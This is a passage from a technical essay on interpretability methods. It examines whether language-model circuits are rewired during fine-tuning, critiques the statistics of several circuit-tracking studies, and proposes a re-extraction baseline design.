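They trained on 80% of each dataset and used the rest to extract circuits and measure accuracy. For each task, they extracted a circuit before fine-tuning and at ten later checkpoints, using EAP-IG and keeping 5% of the edges. The corrupted inputs for addition and subtraction swap the operation, so the patching compares, for example, 61 + 45 with 61 − 45. A component that reads the digits the same way in both cases would get a low score, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

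Faithfulness was above 80% at nearly every checkpoint. The main exception was addition and subtraction before fine-tuning, at 77.5%, and no task fell below 70%. It isn't entirely clear what these percentages measure. The paper gives KL divergence as the metric, but its formula divides by the full model's score, which would be zero because the full model doesn't diverge from itself. Whatever the metric, a circuit can be faithful to a model that gets most answers wrong. The first circuit describes how the model fails at the task, so one would expect some change in the mechanism by the last checkpoint, when the model succeeds.

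Wang and colleagues measured how much circuits changed during fine-tuning using the change rate, which is the average change from one checkpoint to the next. On tasks involving addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples, the change rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, in both of the other models, and with two alternatives to LoRA. One of these alternatives, IA3, trains fewer parameters and produced lower change rates for both nodes and edges. The largest model, opt-6.7B, had the highest change rates.

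The number of changes shrank as training went on, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the circuit converging. They also compared the first and last circuits, keeping only edges that scored above the 95th percentile. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

### Whether the ratio shows rewiring

In the published abstract, Wang and colleagues say that circuits "maintain high node similarity" while their edges change significantly. The paper supports this with counts and rates of change, but it doesn't report the Jaccard similarity between the nodes of the first and last circuits, and a change rate is not a substitute for that measure.

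The ratio of two or three is also hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Suppose a circuit contains a share $p$ of all the nodes in the model, and one replaces it with a random circuit of the same size. On average, a share $1-p$ of its nodes will leave and an equal number will enter, so the change rate is $2(1-p)$ if entries and exits both count. The same formula applies to edges. With 5% of the edges, the edge change rate is 190%. If $p_N$ is the share of nodes in the circuit, the ratio between the two rates is

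$$\frac{1 - 0.05}{1 - p_N}$$

This ratio equals 2 when the circuit contains 53% of the nodes and 3 when it contains 68%. Wang and colleagues don't say what share of the nodes their circuits contain, but it could well be in this range. In the circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted from Pythia-1.4b, 2.8% of the edges involved 44% of the heads, and a circuit with 5% of the edges would probably involve more. Drawing a new circuit at random for every checkpoint could therefore give the same ratio that Wang and colleagues found.

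The real circuits presumably changed much less than that at each step, but small random changes can give the same ratio too. Suppose each edge has a 10% chance of dropping out, independently of the others. A node with one incoming and one outgoing edge needs both to survive, so it drops out 19% of the time. A node with two of each drops out about 2% of the time. If 15% of the nodes are of the one-and-one type and the rest have two of each, the circuit loses about 4.5% of its nodes and 10% of its edges, a ratio of 2.2. (This ignores nodes that newly selected edges bring back.)

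Node similarity can also exceed edge similarity without any training. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compares pairs of circuits for the same task and finds that they share 49% to 67% of their nodes but only 4% to 6% of their edges, measured by Jaccard similarity. The IOI pair shares 64% of its nodes, while two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 54%.

The decline in changes over time is better evidence that training affected the circuits. If the extraction method were equally noisy at every checkpoint, noise alone would cause about the same number of changes between each pair of consecutive checkpoints. But the noise could shrink during training, for example if the important edges come to score well above the cutoff. The weights may also move less towards the end, since many fine-tuning schedules lower the learning rate (which scales each update). In either case, changes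 would become rarer even if the early ones had nothing to do with learning arithmetic.

### The robustness test

Wang and colleagues partly address noise. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the examples in a dataset with altered ones, such as 7 + 15 instead of 7 + 12, and extracted the circuit again from the same model. They defined robustness as the edge Jaccard similarity between the original circuit and the new one. The pretrained and fine-tuned models both scored clearly higher than a model with random weights.

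This suggests that the circuits reflect something the models learned. It doesn't show that the differences between checkpoints are larger than the differences between two extractions from one checkpoint, because the paper never compares them. The two results are also in different units. For circuits of equal size with Jaccard similarity $J$, the equivalent change rate, counting entries and exits, is

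$$\text{change rate} = \frac{2(1-J)}{1+J}$$

Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from an unchanged model can vary a good deal, so changes between checkpoints need to be compared with this variation. If circuits found in the same model with different examples had a similarity of 0.8, the change rate would be 22%. An edge change rate of 20% between checkpoints would then be no larger than the effect of choosing different arithmetic problems.

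Even then, new data might not be the right source of noise to compare with, because the examples can't cause differences between checkpoints if every checkpoint uses the same ones. A better baseline is the number of edges that cross the cutoff when the weights change slightly for reasons unrelated to the task. One could estimate this by fine-tuning the model on something other than arithmetic and counting the changes in its arithmetic circuit.

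The paper contains one useful yardstick, the overlap between circuits for different tasks. It reports how many edges two circuits share among their 100, 500 or 1,000 highest-scoring edges. The Jaccard equivalents are in brackets.

| Circuits compared | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 (0.34) | 187 (0.23) | 357 (0.22) |
| Addition/subtraction and sequences | 42 (0.27) | 156 (0.18) | 286 (0.17) |
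| A two-step task and the union of its subtasks' circuits | 69 (0.53) | 259 (0.35) | 470 (0.31) |

Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the top 100 edges the addition circuits from before and after fine-tuning share. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different tasks share 42 to 51 of their top 100 edges, although two random sets of 100 edges would usually have none in common. If the two addition circuits shared only about 50, they would be no more alike than the circuits for addition and multiplication, but if they shared 90, it would be hard to call the later one a new circuit.

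In the two-step task, the model solves problems such as (43 − 7) × 21, and its circuit for this task resembles the union of the circuits for the two steps. However, the corrupted problems printed in the paper change only the last number, so patching would mostly find components involved in the second step.

### CircuitLoRA

Wang and colleagues tested whether the edge changes are more than noise by checking whether the layers where they occur are especially useful for fine-tuning. Their method, CircuitLoRA, fine-tunes the model once, finds the five layers with the most edge change, and then trains again from the start with a higher LoRA rank in those layers. In the main comparison, the rank was 32 in the selected layers and 8 in the others. The control, RandomLoRA, gave the higher rank to five layers chosen at random. Each accuracy is the average of five runs.

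The last column of the table gives the learning rate that CircuitLoRA used in the selected layers. In the other layers it was 0.0003.

| Task | CircuitLoRA | RandomLoRA | Gain (points) | Learning rate in selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication and division | 96.0% | 95.5% | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Linear functions | 99.4% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 0.0004 |
| Least common multiple | 92.6% | 90.4% | 2.2 | 0.0004 |
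| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 82.7% | 77.5% | 5.2 | 0.0004 or 0.0005 |
| Number sequences | 92.2% | 81.7% | 10.5 | 0.0006 |

CircuitLoRA did better than RandomLoRA on all five tasks, and on the four other ranges of addition and subtraction. However, the paper's list of settings omits RandomLoRA's learning rates. If RandomLoRA used 0.0003 throughout, as most of the ordinary LoRA runs did, the two methods differed in learning rate as well as in choice of layers. The largest gain came on the task with the highest learning rate in the selected layers, and the smallest on the task with the lowest. This only suggests that learning rate contributed to the gains, since multiplication and linear functions left little room for improvement. A fair control would use CircuitLoRA's learning rates and scaling factor $\alpha$ in its random layers.

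The 2.46% improvement over ordinary LoRA in the abstract is the average gain, in percentage points, across nine tasks. The gain on the Sequences task is 8.8 points, and the average over the other eight is about 1.7.

Even a gain measured with proper controls would show only that these layers are good places to add trainable parameters. The edge changes are concentrated in the middle layers on some tasks and in later layers on others, so choosing five adjacent layers in that part of the model might work equally well. Results on the two-step task hint that the exact edges don't matter much. Accuracy was 67.2% when the layers came from the task's own circuit, 65.5% when they came from the union of its subtasks' circuits, and 62.3% when they were random. Circuits for other tasks therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement over random layers.

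A gain for these layers also does not show whether the nodes stayed the same. To test that, one could choose layers by their node changes, or by how far their weights moved, and see whether choosing them by edge changes still worked better.

### Circuit distance in larger models

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits through fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Their nodes are individual weight matrices, so an attention head counts as four nodes and an MLP block as two. They kept a score for every edge instead of a list of selected edges. Circuit distance (CD) adds up how much each edge's causal effect $I(e)$ changes between the weights $\theta$ and the later weights $\theta'$:

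$$CD = \sum_{e} \big| I(e)^{\theta} - I(e)^{\theta'} \big|$$

This avoids counting edges that just cross a cutoff as changes. They also measured circuit stability (CS), which is close to a re-extraction baseline. At a single checkpoint, they extracted circuits from two random subsets, each containing 20% of the data, and calculated the rank correlation between the circuits' edge scores. The table shows results for the attention components of Mistral-7B, with distances in units of $10^{-5}$.

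| Tasks | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Circuit distance | Circuit stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns, sentiment and Winogrande, using only examples the model got right | 100% | 0.80–1.06 | 0.80–0.85 |
| The same three tasks, using all examples | Above 70% | 0.89–1.12 | 0.68–0.85 |
| Boolean logic, arithmetic and syntactic agreement | Below 40% | 1.35–1.89 | 0.45–0.53 |

Circuits changed even when the model already answered every example correctly. In that case, the average distance was about 59% of the average for tasks the model did badly, and accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits migrate whether or not the model needs to learn the task. For the claims about arithmetic, this means more than half of a circuit's change might happen without the model learning anything about the task.

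Some of this distance may be noise from the extraction method. It was largest for the tasks with the lowest stability, where two extractions from the same checkpoint disagreed most. Chen and colleagues interpret low stability as a sign that the model's knowledge is still unsettled, but a noisy extraction method would also produce low stability. They did not calculate the circuit *distance* between two subsets at one checkpoint, which would show how much of the distance between checkpoints exceeds the noise.

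The results on induction (continuing an earlier pattern) are harder to explain by noise. When Mistral-7B was trained on this task alone, its accuracy fell from 45% to zero by the second epoch, then rose to 88% by the tenth. Stability fell from 0.63 to 0.16, then rose to 0.89. The distance from the first circuit was 1.25 after one epoch and 1.35 after ten, on the scale used for these runs. At the end, two samples of data gave similar circuits, but the distance from the first circuit had not shrunk. Noise in the first circuit could account for part of this distance, but probably not all of it. Because stability changes during training, a single noise estimate is also not enough for a whole run.

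Chen and colleagues report that attention components changed consistently more than MLP components. On gendered pronouns, however, their table shows the reverse (0.89 for attention and 0.95 for MLP). The comparison is also difficult because only 64 of roughly 4,000 components belong to MLP blocks. The formula is a sum, so unless the reported values are averages, attention would have a larger total simply because it has more edges.

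They then tested whether a circuit can show which weights to train. They unfroze the 800 components that had mattered most in the model before fine-tuning, and compared the result with unfreezing 800 random ones. On arithmetic, training the circuit's components was not substantially better than training random ones. Performance improved substantially when they instead chose components from the circuit found after an ordinary fine-tuning run. This is consistent with CircuitLoRA, which also needs a circuit from after fine-tuning to choose its layers. The layers or components that matter after fine-tuning may be useful to train, but they can't be reliably identified from the initial circuit.

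### Base and instruction-tuned models

The studies of entity tracking and arithmetic had reached different conclusions about whether fine-tuning strengthens a circuit or rewires it. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) examined this question on another task by comparing three base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. The task was to complete a sentence after a false statement, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball". The base models repeated the false answer 65% to 87% of the time, and the instruction-tuned models 22% to 37%. Pandere and colleagues scored heads with a gradient-based method and edges with EAP-IG, then measured the Jaccard similarity between each base model and its tuned version.

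| Model | Top 10 heads | Top 10 edges | Top 50 edges | Top 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

With ten heads and ten edges, the gap is at most one item. It grows mainly as the list of edges gets longer. Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to use the top 50 edges, and to call an overlap above 0.6 high and one below 0.3 low. By this rule, no model had rewired its edges, although Qwen and Gemma fell between the two thresholds. Qwen's overlap for its top 20 heads, 0.54, was also in this middle range.

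All of these overlaps are far above the level for random lists, but Pandere and colleagues have no re-extraction baseline. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) partly fills this gap. It studies anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. Base and instruction-tuned models shared 64% to 66% of their top edges, while the circuits for low and high anchors within a single model shared 66% to 71%. Instruction tuning therefore changed the top edges only slightly more than switching from a low anchor to a high one.

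Pandere and colleagues also disabled the five heads that most favored the false statement, which made the base models follow it less often, by 31 to 83 percentage points. In the tuned models the drop was 10 to 34 points, partly because they followed it less to begin with. Disabling five random heads from the same half of the model had almost no effect on average. The same kind of head therefore mattered before and after tuning, even though the models' answers had changed a great deal.

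Whether nodes stay the same also depends on what counts as a node. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares the 200 most important neurons in base and instruction-tuned models. Only 8.5% to 29% of the neurons were the same for refusing harmful requests, recalling capitals and subject-verb agreement, although they stayed concentrated in the same late layers. Many of these changes would not have been visible if the nodes had been whole MLP blocks.

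Conversely, a circuit's edges can stay in place while the weights behind them change. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a form of fine-tuning that concentrates a behavior in fewer edges. A circuit found in the original model with the same selection rule contains a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% for a random set of the same size. But on IOI in GPT-2, the condensed circuit had a KL divergence of 0.056, while a matched circuit from the original model had 0.50. The paper includes the caveat that this overlap can't show that the computation stayed the same, because the weights moved.

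## Repeated extraction from a model that has not changed

The re-extraction baseline is the overlap between circuits extracted repeatedly from the same weights. Suppose two checkpoints have an edge similarity of 0.5. If two extractions from a single checkpoint, on different samples of the same kind of prompt, have a similarity of 0.95, the circuit has changed between the checkpoints. If those two extractions also have a similarity of 0.5, the comparison gives no evidence of change. Few of the checkpoint studies measured anything like this baseline, and it can't be looked up because it depends on the model, the task, the method and the amount of data.

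### A circuit as an estimate of an average

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit extraction as a statistical problem, much like estimating an average height from a sample of people. For one clean input $x$ and its corrupted partner $x'$, the effect of edge $e$ is

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

where $Y$ is the model's score on the task and $M_e$ is what the edge carries. Patching measures this effect exactly for one pair of inputs. A circuit for the whole task needs the average effect over every pair the task could include:

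$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\big[S(e, x, x')\big]$$

Nobody can run every pair, so researchers average over a sample and keep the edges with the largest averages.

An edge's average effect over a sample of inputs is unreliable if the effect varies a lot between inputs. Méloux and colleagues patched the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI and Greater-Than and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

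Take the two edges from the earlier example whose scores of 0.051 and 0.049 put them on either side of the cutoff. With 100 sentences and standard deviations as large as the means, a sample would rank them in the wrong order about 39% of the time. If the standard deviations were half the means, it would do so about 29% of the time. To bring the risk down to 5%, one would need about 3,400 sentences in the noisier case and 850 in the other. (This assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent and roughly normal.)

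### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to see how this noise affects whole circuits. They made 100 new datasets by sampling prompts from the original with replacement, so each repeated some prompts and left others out, and extracted a circuit from each with EAP-IG. In separate experiments, they generated fresh datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average edge similarity between pairs of circuits. The error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

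| Task | Model | Resampled | Fresh data | Paraphrased | Error, resampled | Error, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% | 24% |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% | 18% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% | 15% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% | 22% |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% | 3% |
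| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 80% | 77% |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 75% | 74% |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 8% | 6% |

The average similarity under resampling was 0.56. For two circuits of equal size, this means that about 28% of the edges in each are missing from the other, even though the model has not changed. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its similarity under resampling is at least 0.8. Only GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement meets this threshold, and it appears to consist of a single edge.

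The other circuits are small too. With the default settings, the IOI circuits in both Llama models have seven edges, so replacing one edge lowers the similarity to 0.75. Several of the circuits also match the full model poorly. On subject-verb agreement, the Llama circuits disagree with the full model on at least three-quarters of the inputs, so their instability is weak evidence about how stable a good circuit would be. The result for IOI in GPT-2 small is more informative because those circuits have an error of only 11% but a similarity of just 0.67. These values should not be carried over to checkpoint studies that keep thousands of edges.

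Fresh or paraphrased prompts gave more stable circuits than resampling did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording even though individual edges fluctuate. But the errors also differ greatly between the experiments. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the error was 66% with resampled prompts and 15% with fresh ones, and resampling alone is unlikely to explain that gap. The experiments probably started from different prompts, in which case the columns aren't directly comparable.

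All of these figures are for edges. They don't show how much the node lists varied.

### Errors that more data won't remove

Sampling noise shrinks as one adds prompts, but an approximate scoring method can be wrong in the same way on every sample. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the variation between circuits to how EAP-IG calculates its scores. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient over its $K$ steps by the total change in the activation, as if the activation changed by the same amount at every step. Their alternative, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change that happens during that step:

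$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is one number in the activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient there. An edge's score adds this up over all the numbers the edge carries. In an invented example with four steps, the activation goes from 0 to 1, but most of the change comes late, when the gradient is already small:

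| Step | Gradient | Change in activation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

The average gradient is 0.875, so the EAP-IG score is also 0.875, while the CEAP score is 0.30. If the activation contributes to the output through a separate term, the output changes by about 0.30.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches in the same order as real patching would, while integrated gradients does not always do so. In a transformer, the branches feed into one another, so the proof supports CEAP but does not guarantee anything about its circuits.

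The comparison of CEAP with EAP-IG covered GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. For each task, a circuit was extracted with each method from each of four samples of 1,000 prompts, and all six pairs of circuits were compared. CEAP's edge similarity was higher than EAP-IG's or about the same, and its circuits matched the full model's behavior about as well as EAP-IG's did. Both methods used the same prompts, so any gain must have come from the scoring. Some of the re-extraction noise in EAP-IG studies is therefore avoidable.

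Stability does not prove that a method is accurate, though. A method that always returned the lowest-numbered edges would have a perfect re-extraction baseline.

### Changing the settings

Even with the same model and prompts, researchers must choose a scoring method, a way of combining scores across prompts and a replacement for the missing edges. Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from several such choices with the median circuit, the one most typical of the set. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the median circuit has seven edges. The shared-edge counts in the table follow from the reported sizes and similarities.

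| Setting | Edges | Edges shared with the median circuit | Edge similarity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 65% |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs, median score | 11 | 5 | 0.39 | 65% |
| EAP | 7 | 4 | 0.40 | 64% |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 117 | 5 | 0.04 | 64% |
| Gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs only | 448 | 7 | 0.02 | 59% |

The last circuit contains all seven of the median circuit's edges, so its low similarity to the median is entirely due to its larger size. In other cases, the circuits do differ in which edges they include. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned model, one version of EAP-IG returned 28 edges and another returned 10, and they shared only three.

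The choice of corrupted input also affects how similar the extracted circuits are. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the similarity between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. A circuit that helps the model cope with small disturbances may differ from one that matters when the disturbance is large, so changing the noise strength partly changes what is being measured.

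Even if a checkpoint study holds all of these settings fixed, its conclusion may hold for only one method. The obvious check is to repeat the comparison with a second method.

### Which edges come back

The variation between extracted circuits is far from random. Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 circuits for Greater-Than, which together used only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. Of the 50 edges selected most often, 27 run between MLP blocks, from the input to an MLP block, or from an MLP block to the output. Only 91 edges in the whole graph don't involve an attention head, so edges of this kind are heavily overrepresented.

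In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) found something similar in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They adapted ACDC to find circuits for recognizing one class of object, such as a golf ball. For the corrupted input, they used the image with the object removed and the gap filled in. They extracted 20 circuits per class, each from a different sample of 128 images.

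Circuits for the same class had an edge similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the extractions for a class. Edges from attention heads to later attention or MLP blocks were less stable, and most appeared in fewer than half of the extractions.

If the same is true of language models across checkpoints, edge similarity will depend a good deal on how many of the selected edges start at attention heads. Node similarity will also have a high minimum, because nearly every circuit includes the MLP blocks. Reporting heads and MLP blocks separately would help with both problems.

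Żukowska and colleagues think the variation reflects redundancy in the model, where several overlapping subgraphs can do the same job. That may be part of it, but similarity also rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 to 128 images, which suggests that sampling noise accounts for some of the variation. Because their method removes edges one at a time, a small early difference can also affect which edges it removes later.

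### When the inputs really use different circuits

More data won't make two circuits match if the model processes their prompts differently. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, written from several templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

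This seems to conflict with the high similarity that Méloux and colleagues found across paraphrased datasets. One possible explanation is that averaging over many varied prompts hides the differences between them, since two sets with a similar mix of templates will have similar averages.

A circuit extracted from mixed templates can also change when neither template's circuit does. Suppose half the prompts use a template that depends on edge $p$, and half use one that depends on edge $q$. Each edge affects only its own template's prompts, with an effect of 0.6 for $p$ and 0.4 for $q$. Their average scores over the dataset are 0.3 and 0.2, so a cutoff of 0.25 keeps only $p$. If later training makes the model more confident on the second template and raises the effect of $q$ to 0.6, the average for $q$ rises to 0.3 and $q$ enters the circuit. Extracting a separate circuit for each template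 would show that each still uses the same edge as before.

In work on circuit stability, Sun measures how much a model's circuit varies between groups of inputs, such as easier and harder versions of the same problem, rather than trying to remove this variation. In three case studies, how stable the circuit is across groups helps to predict how well the model generalizes. Low similarity between groups may therefore be a real property of a checkpoint, and it should be measured separately from the similarity between random samples of the same inputs.

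### What Certified Circuits guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with unstable components by leaving them out. Their procedure works with any extraction method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$ and extract a circuit from what remains. Do this 1,000 times.
2. Certify a component as "in" if it is in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits, and as "out" if it is missing from more than that share, using a statistical test to allow for the limited number of runs.
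3. Abstain on every other component and leave it out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers any combination of up to $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For IOI in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used $\tau = 0.90$ and $p = 0.95$, which gives $r = 9$. Nine edits can change the share of circuits that include a component by at most $1 - 0.95^9 = 0.37$. A component that was in more than 90% of the circuits would therefore still be in at least 53%.

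This means the majority can't switch from including a component to excluding it. But the component might no longer pass the 90% threshold, so running the whole procedure on the edited dataset could lead to an abstention. The theorem states that the certified decision itself stays the same, which is slightly more than the proof establishes.

The certified circuits were smaller than the EAP-IG ones at the same accuracy. They used 12.9% of the edges instead of 30% on IOI, and 1% instead of 4% on Greater-Than. The Greater-Than setting is rather extreme, because it deletes each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average. More than a third of the runs would have no prompts at all unless the code redraws empty samples.

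The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the weights, the corrupted inputs or the extraction settings, and a stable component isn't necessarily part of the right explanation. Certification could still be useful for comparing checkpoints, because if an edge is certified as part of the circuit at one checkpoint and as outside it at the next, a few unusual prompts can't explain the difference. If the procedure abstains on an edge at either checkpoint, that edge would not count as a change.

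### Overlap with circuits for other tasks

A high node similarity may have little to do with the task. Li and Subramani (2026) found that circuits for different tasks overlap so much that ablating one harms the others about equally. If a circuit consists mostly of components that the model uses for nearly everything, its node list will barely change from one task to another. The list could also stay much the same even if training changed how the model does the original task.

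Suppose the IOI circuits at two checkpoints have 100 nodes each and share 94 of them, a similarity of 94/106, or 0.89. If 80 of the shared nodes also appear in the circuit for every other task, only 20 nodes in each circuit are at all specific to IOI. The two circuits share 14 of those, so the similarity between these smaller sets is 14/26, or 0.54. A checkpoint study should therefore report both the overlap between checkpoints for one task and the overlap between tasks at one checkpoint.

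Wu and colleagues needed this comparison when they studied models trained with most of their weights set to zero. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a similar amount. They therefore could not conclude that the models were merging the circuits for a task's templates into one.

Some circuits are more specific than this. In the vision models, the edges that recurred in every extraction overlapped much more between dog breeds than between unrelated classes.

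### A worked design

The re-extraction baseline may itself change during training, so it needs to be measured at every checkpoint compared. Wu and colleagues found that when a prompt has only a small effect on the model's output, scores are spread more evenly over many edges. If this also holds across checkpoints, a model that has barely learned the task will have more edges near the cutoff and less repeatable circuits. Chen and colleagues saw repeatability vary widely while fine-tuning Mistral-7B on induction.

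Consider an early checkpoint E and a late checkpoint L, with 3,200 prompts from one template. All the numbers below are invented.

1. Divide the prompts at random into 16 sets of 200, and group the sets into eight pairs.
2. Extract a circuit from every set at both checkpoints, with the same corrupted inputs, settings and number of edges. This takes 32 extractions.
3. For each pair of sets, $a$ and $b$, calculate the similarity within checkpoints and between them.
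4. Subtract the second from the first to get the gap.

In symbols, the gap is

$$g = \frac{J(E_a, E_b) + J(L_a, L_b)}{2} - \frac{J(E_a, L_b) + J(E_b, L_a)}{2}$$

where $E_a$ is the circuit from set $a$ at checkpoint E, and so on. Every comparison is between two different sets of prompts. If the weights have not changed and the extraction method involves no randomness, $E_a$ is identical to $L_a$ and $E_b$ to $L_b$, so the gap is exactly zero.

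Comparing $E_a$ with $L_a$ instead would be unfair, because the between-checkpoint comparison would use the same prompts for both extractions, while the within-checkpoint comparison would use different ones. Two checkpoints could then look more alike than two extractions from one checkpoint.

| Pair | Nodes, within | Nodes, between | Node gap | Edges, within | Edges, between | Edge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
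| 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.88 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.87 | −0.01 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

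A bootstrap interval can be computed by drawing eight edge gaps at random with replacement from the original eight, averaging them, and repeating this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages runs from about 0.09 to 0.13. The same procedure for nodes gives about −0.01 to 0.03. The resampling should use whole pairs of sets, because the four similarities in a pair come from the same prompts and aren't independent.

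Two extractions from the same checkpoint differ in about 28% of their edges. Between checkpoints, the edge similarity is 0.45, which corresponds to a 38% difference. Without the within-checkpoint columns, a researcher might conclude that the model had replaced 38% of its connections. The edges did change by more than the extraction noise, but by much less than the raw similarity suggests. The node similarity between checkpoints is 0.87, and there is no clear evidence that the nodes changed.

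If the chance baselines are 0.50 for nodes and 0.03 for edges, node similarity could fall by at most 0.38 before reaching chance, and edge similarity by 0.53. The node gap is about 3% of its available range, and the edge gap is about 21%. Across their intervals, the node gap is at most about 8% of its range and the edge gap is at least 17%. So in this example the edges changed more than the nodes, even after allowing for noise and chance.

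The average can hide a difference in repeatability between checkpoints. If the within-checkpoint edge similarity were 0.46 at E and 0.66 at L, the average would still be 0.56, but some of the gap could come from circuits becoming more repeatable rather than from the model using new edges. Researchers should therefore report the two values separately.

The gap also includes the effect of further training of any kind. If we trained a copy of checkpoint E on unrelated text for the same number of steps and its edge gap from E was 0.08, only about 0.03 of the original 0.11 might be related to the task.

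## Tests of whether different circuits compute different things

With enough repeated extractions, a researcher can show that the edges at two checkpoints differ by more than noise. That difference may still not affect what the model does, because two different edge lists can describe the same mechanism. A transfer test checks for this by taking a circuit found under one condition and running it under another. Makou and colleagues ran such tests on circuits that they extracted from the same weights using different inputs. Their results show how much two edge lists can differ when the mechanism is probably the same, but they can't show whether training changes a mechanism, because the study didn't compare checkpoints.

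### A copying task with common and rare words

Each prompt in the experiment has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target, which followed those five words the first time. The corrupted version replaces the repeated words with random ones, which leaves nothing to copy. The rule doesn't depend on the words, so Makou and colleagues could change the inputs without changing the task.

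They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data and matched the bands for word length. For a fifth condition, the control, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They took three samples of words for each condition and ran ACDC on every sample in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The similarity between circuits from the same band serves as a re-extraction baseline.

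| Model | Edge similarity, same band | Edge similarity, different bands | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

All five gaps are statistically significant but small. If the circuits are of equal size, the similarities in Pythia-1.4b mean that two circuits from the same band differ in 44% of their edges, and two from different bands differ in 46%. A study with one circuit per band would have measured only the 46% difference, and might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

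### Running each circuit on the other bands

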